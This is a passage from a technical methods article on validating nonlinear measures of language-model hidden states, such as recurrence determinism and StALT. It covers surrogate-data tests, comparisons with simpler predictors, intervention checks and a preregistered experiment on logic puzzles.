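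2. Choose a procedure that generates series consistent with this hypothesis. For independent numbers, shuffling the original values is enough.
3. Generate the surrogates.
4. Compute a statistic, such as determinism, for each surrogate.
5. Compute the same statistic for the original series.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the original stands out from the surrogates.

Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, recommend a rank-based test. Suppose a researcher expects the original to have higher determinism than the surrogates and generates 19 of them. If the null hypothesis is true, the original is the same kind of series as the surrogates, so the chance that it ranks highest of the 20 is 1/20, or 5 percent. In general, a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate α needs 1/α − 1 surrogates. If an unusually low value would also count, a 5 percent test needs 39 surrogates, because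 the original then has a 2/40 chance of ranking either highest or lowest.

The researcher must choose the statistic before seeing how well it separates the original from the surrogates. Someone who tries ten independent statistics at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis is also easy to overinterpret. Schreiber and Schmitz compared a monthly climate index of 1,560 values with 99 surrogates, and the original did not stand out. They still think the climate is probably nonlinear, and that a single series covers too little of the climate's behaviour to show it.

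### Surrogates that keep the linear correlations

Shuffling is a weak test for hidden states, since almost any text has some order. A stricter surrogate uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a series as a sum of waves. The researcher keeps the strength of each wave, gives it a random starting position (its phase) and adds the waves back together. The new series has the same linear correlations as the original and is otherwise random.

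Better surrogates also keep the original set of values, because the way a quantity is measured can make a linear process look nonlinear. In an example from Schreiber and Schmitz, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, but the recording contains its cube. Cubing leaves 1 unchanged but turns 3 into 27, so ordinary fluctuations become bursts. Surrogates with the same values and wave strengths show similar bursts, so the test correctly detects no nonlinearity in the process. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996) showed in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* that the simplest way to make such surrogates can cause false detections. Their improved method alternates between restoring the wave strengths and restoring the values.

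*Machine learning for enhancing the ablation outcomes using recurrence quantification analysis*, a study of electrical signals from the heart, shows why a raw recurrence measure is hard to interpret. Determinism was 0.93 in the original signals and averaged 0.86 in 100 surrogates, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The difference is clear, but the surrogates had most of the determinism without any nonlinear structure.

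Two features of generated text cause trouble for Fourier surrogates:

- **Mismatched ends.** The method treats the series as a closed loop, so a gap between the last value and the first acts like a sudden jump. Random phases spread this jump over the whole surrogate as rapid wiggles. In one example, the jump accounted for only 0.45 percent of the series' power but visibly roughened the surrogate. Cutting the series from 1,500 points to 1,350, so that its ends matched, solved the problem. *Surrogate Data Method Requires End-Matched Segmentation of Electroencephalographic Signals to Estimate Non-linearity* recommends the same for EEG. With thousands of components per hidden state, a good match in all of them is unlikely.
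- **Drift.** Nolte, Sander and colleagues warn that rhythms that start and stop cause false positives in brain recordings, and changes of topic could do the same in text. One remedy, which *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes, is to cut the series into stable segments, make a surrogate of each and join them.

For a series of vectors, the researcher adds the same random phases to every component, which preserves the linear relations between components. This also makes the plain method independent of the choice of axes, because rotating the hidden states before randomizing gives the same result as rotating them afterwards. Restoring each component's values separately makes the result depend on the axes again.

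A more basic objection is that the null hypothesis may be uninteresting. Luo, Nakamura and Small make this point in *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* about systems already known to be nonlinear, and every transformer is nonlinear by design. Also, probably no text would produce the phase-randomized hidden states. The original series contains near-copies wherever a phrase repeats, and phase randomization removes them by mixing all positions together. Rejecting the null hypothesis may therefore show only that the original hidden states came from a text.

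A convincing reading of a language model should pass six tests, and a comparison with surrogates is only one of them.

### Test 1: recover known answers

A researcher should first run the analysis code on systems with known exponents or periods, to check for programming errors, unsuitable settings and records that are too short. The test record should be as long as the one planned for the language model, with only one channel if the real analysis will use one.

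Recurrent networks are suitable for validation because the QR method gives their exponents directly. The soft-token loop is even closer to a language model. Jones proved that one loop has an attracting orbit of period 8, so a recurrence plot of a trajectory on that orbit must have diagonal lines 8 steps apart. At another setting, orbits of periods 2 and 3 both attract nearby states. An analysis of that loop should find period 2 or period 3, depending on where the run starts.

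### Test 2: beat surrogates suited to text

For text, it makes more sense to randomize the tokens and feed them to the model with teacher forcing, so that the hidden states come from a real forward pass.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens, same model | Word counts | Word order | Vocabulary |
| Phase-randomized activations | Linear correlations | All other structure | Smoothed noise |
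| n-gram text, same model | Short phrases | Longer structure | Local phrasing |
| Original text, untrained model | The text and the network's design | Everything learned in training | Repeated tokens |

An n-gram generator draws each token according to how often it followed the previous n − 1 tokens in a collection of text. With n = 3, if "door" followed "the red" seven times out of ten, the generator writes "door" after "the red" 70 percent of the time. The counts should come from many other answers to the same kind of problem. In a single answer of 1,000 tokens, most pairs of tokens occur only once, so the generator would copy long passages. The false-alarm rate of 5 percent is approximate for these surrogates, because the researcher must estimate the generator from data.

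### Test 3: add information to simpler measures

A nonlinear statistic can pass every surrogate test and still measure little more than the number of tokens in the answer. Validation should therefore compare it with at least six simpler measures: the length of the answer, the average next-token entropy, the rate of repeated phrases, the same nonlinear statistic computed on the text alone, the average step-to-step change in the hidden states, and a linear probe.

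The researcher fits one predictor to all six measures, then adds the nonlinear statistic and checks whether predictions improve on new problems. Separate scores are not enough, because two measures that are each right 85 percent of the time may fail on different answers or on the same ones, in which case combining them gains nothing. Pham and colleagues did not fit such a combined predictor, but they found that length identified mainly the easiest and hardest puzzles, while recurrence did about equally well at all puzzle sizes. Ugail and Howard recommend that future comparisons match the entropy of the output across prompts.

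### The May 2026 study of hidden-state change

Step-to-step change is a strong competitor. Kotaro Furuya and Takahito Tanimura tested it in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. For the hidden state h(t, l) at step t and layer l, they computed two distances:

a(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

b(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

The first measures change between steps and the second change between layers. At each step, a softmax turns the values b(t, l)/τ into weights w(t, l) for the layers, and the final measure is

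StALT = average over t of Σₗ w(t, l) a(t, l)

Suppose there are two layers, the first with b = 3 and a = 5 and the second with b = 1 and a = 2. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so this step contributes 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 2 ≈ 4.6. The method needs no training, embedding or recurrence threshold.

Furuya and Tanimura applied it to five reasoning models and two ordinary ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For length and entropy, lower values count as predicting success. Each cell below gives the average for three Qwen3 models, then the average for two other reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b.

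| Problems | Length | Next-token entropy | Plain step-to-step change | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.66 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.58 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
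| Other subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.58 |

Across the 25 combinations of reasoning model and problem set, StALT scored higher than length in 9, the same in 4 and lower in 12. All nine higher scores came from Qwen3 models, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. They argue that StALT measures more than length because it still predicted success among answers of similar length. That check covered one model and one problem set, and it grouped answers only coarsely by length. They did not combine StALT with length or compare it with a linear probe trained on the same data.

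StALT may be more useful early in an answer, when the final length is unknown. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it scored 0.69 on the first quarter of the tokens, 0.73 on the first half and 0.74 on the whole answer. But finding the first quarter requires knowing the final length, so a practical test would stop after a fixed number of tokens.

The layer weighting is also simpler in practice than its formula. In the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, the score barely changed as τ rose from near 0 to 10. At the low end, the softmax gives all the weight to one layer, so StALT is essentially the step-to-step distance in the layer with the largest update. A recurrence measure that requires a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens should predict better than that distance does.

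### Test 4: predict on unseen tasks and models

The researcher fixes every setting, including whether high values mean success or failure, and applies the measure unchanged to a new task and a new model. This test rules out a pattern specific to one model or set of problems. Plain step-to-step change fails it. On MATH-500, step-to-step change scored 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B but 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the ordinary models, so a rule that predicts success from more movement would do worse than guessing on the second model.

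Jones provides a good example of predictions fixed in advance. Just past a setting where a periodic orbit disappears, trajectories linger near its old position, and how long they linger can be predicted from the network's derivatives using bifurcation theory. Jones made 48 such forecasts before running the test trajectories, at transitions that had not been used to develop the method. Forty-two were within one cycle of the measured time. The forecasts covered new settings of one small model, so they did not test the method on other models.

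### Test 5: respond as predicted to an intervention

A reading may predict success only because both depend on something else, such as the problem's difficulty. To test this, a researcher can change the activations during generation and check whether the reading and the behaviour both change as predicted. A random change of the same size serves as the control.

Jones's analysis of one small model suggests that steering creates chaos mainly by making tokens compete for probability. If so, shifting the token scores without changing the hidden states should create chaos too. Chaos appeared in 241 of 6,837 such settings, and all but one of those 241 had a nonzero shift. Steering the hidden states produced chaos in 331 of 5,353 settings, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the two kinds of change were not matched in strength.

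Furuya and Tanimura changed prompts and training instead of activations. On mathematics problems, StALT rose when they switched on a model's thinking mode, as they had predicted. When they put part of a worked solution in the prompt, StALT fell for both correct and incorrect answers. On GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with thinking mode off, contrary to their prediction. They suggest that recalling facts dilutes the signal in long answers, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. These interventions also changed the text, which could explain the changes in StALT.

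An intervention on activations has to be small, because a strong push can cause failures that have nothing to do with the readout. In Qwen2.5-7B, Jones found that the largest push that changed accuracy on a multiplication task by no more than 5 percentage points was 1 percent of a hidden state's typical length.

### Test 6: survive changes of layer, metric and threshold

A result should not depend on one arbitrary setting. Jones's result barely changes with the threshold for chaos. Raising the minimum exponent from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the share of settings classed as chaotic in one region only from 30.1 to 29.8 percent. StALT is more sensitive to τ, and its score for SmolLM3-3B on MATH-500 fell from 0.72 at τ = 1 to 0.44 at τ = 10.

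Furuya and Tanimura also replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity. On GSM8K, step-to-step similarity scored between 0.16 and 0.19 for the Qwen3 models. A score of 0.17 is as informative as 0.83, since reversing the sign of the measure turns one into the other, but they take the low scores as evidence that the direction of the hidden states contains little of the signal. Low similarity means a large change of direction, so the cosine result agrees with the Euclidean one on these problems. On MATH-500, the reversed scores were 0.64 to 0.67, somewhat below StALT's.

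### How the published studies score

A dash means that the study reports no such test.

| Study | 1. Known answers | 2. Surrogates | 3. Added information | 4. New tasks and models | 5. Intervention | 6. Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, soft-token loop | Yes | Not needed | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Jaca and colleagues | – | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Ugail and Howard | – | – | – | – | Partly | Partly |
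| Pham and colleagues | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024, 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Furuya and Tanimura | – | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Jones did not need surrogates because the exponents came from running the loop itself, not from a recorded series. That row has a "no" because chaos in the loop did not help predict the accuracy of ordinary answers once Jones controlled for difficulty. None of the studies of ordinary text fully passes any test. Du and Tanaka-Ishii come closest on surrogates, because they used shuffled words and an untrained model, but they did not compare their results with n-gram text. Pham and colleagues tested new puzzles, but only with the same model and the same puzzle sizes.

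### A complete experiment

The following design tests whether determinism in the hidden states helps distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same puzzle. Comparing attempts at one puzzle removes differences in difficulty and most differences in vocabulary.

**Model and data.** The researcher samples DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6 on the logic puzzles that Pham and colleagues used. The model solved 55 percent of their 3×3 puzzles, so many puzzles should have both successes and failures. The puzzles are synthetic, so a program can generate more. The researcher collects 400 puzzles with at least three successes and three failures in ten attempts, which gives 4,000 attempts, and uses 200 puzzles to fit the predictors and 200 to test them.

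The statistic is determinism, computed over tokens 101 to 1,100 of each attempt. Attempts that end before token 1,100 don't count toward the ten. The fixed length keeps answer length from affecting determinism through the size of the recurrence plot. A teacher-forced pass in 32-bit arithmetic recovers the hidden states at layer 18 of 28. After subtracting the average vector at each position, the researcher computes determinism from the angles between states, with a recurrence rate of 5 percent, a minimum line length of 3 and a Theiler window of 50.

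The first null hypothesis is that determinism is no higher in the model's attempts than when the same model reads n-gram text. To test it, the researcher takes one attempt from each of the 200 test puzzles and compares it with 19 n-gram surrogates. If the hypothesis is true, about 10 attempts should have higher determinism than all 19 of their surrogates, and the chance of 16 or more doing so is 4.4 percent.

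The second and more important null hypothesis is that determinism does not improve prediction beyond the six simpler measures. For each test puzzle, the researcher computes how often a predictor ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, with and without determinism among its inputs.

**Sample size.** For a puzzle with five successes and five failures, this score has a standard deviation of about 0.19 by chance. If the scores of the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their average difference is

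0.19 × √(2 × 0.1) / √200 ≈ 0.006

The experiment would then detect a true gain of 0.02 about nine times in ten. A pilot run should check the assumed correlation.

The researcher can also test the readout by intervening on the hidden states. The researcher uses the fitting puzzles to compute the average difference between hidden states in records with high and low determinism. If high determinism goes with failure, pushing the states toward low determinism should lead to more successes than a random push of the same size, 1 percent of the typical hidden-state length. With 2,000 attempts for each kind of push, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 1.6 percentage points, so an improvement of 5 points would usually be detectable.

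The researcher publishes all these choices, and the results that would count as failure, before generating the test attempts:

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Known answers | The recurrence plots miss the period in any of 40 periodic soft-token loops |
| Surrogates | Fewer than 16 of the 200 attempts rank first |
| Added information | The 95 percent interval for the gain includes zero or lies below it |
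| New tasks and models | The same happens on 2×5 puzzles or with Qwen3-8B, with all settings fixed |
| Intervention | The targeted push does not lead to significantly more successes than the random one |
| Other settings | The gain is positive in fewer than 15 of 18 combinations of three layers, two distances and three recurrence rates |

If determinism added no information, that would be enough to reject it as a useful readout for this task, even if every attempt beat its surrogates. Beating n-gram text would show only that the model's answers have structure beyond short phrases, which anyone can see by reading the answers, without the hidden states.
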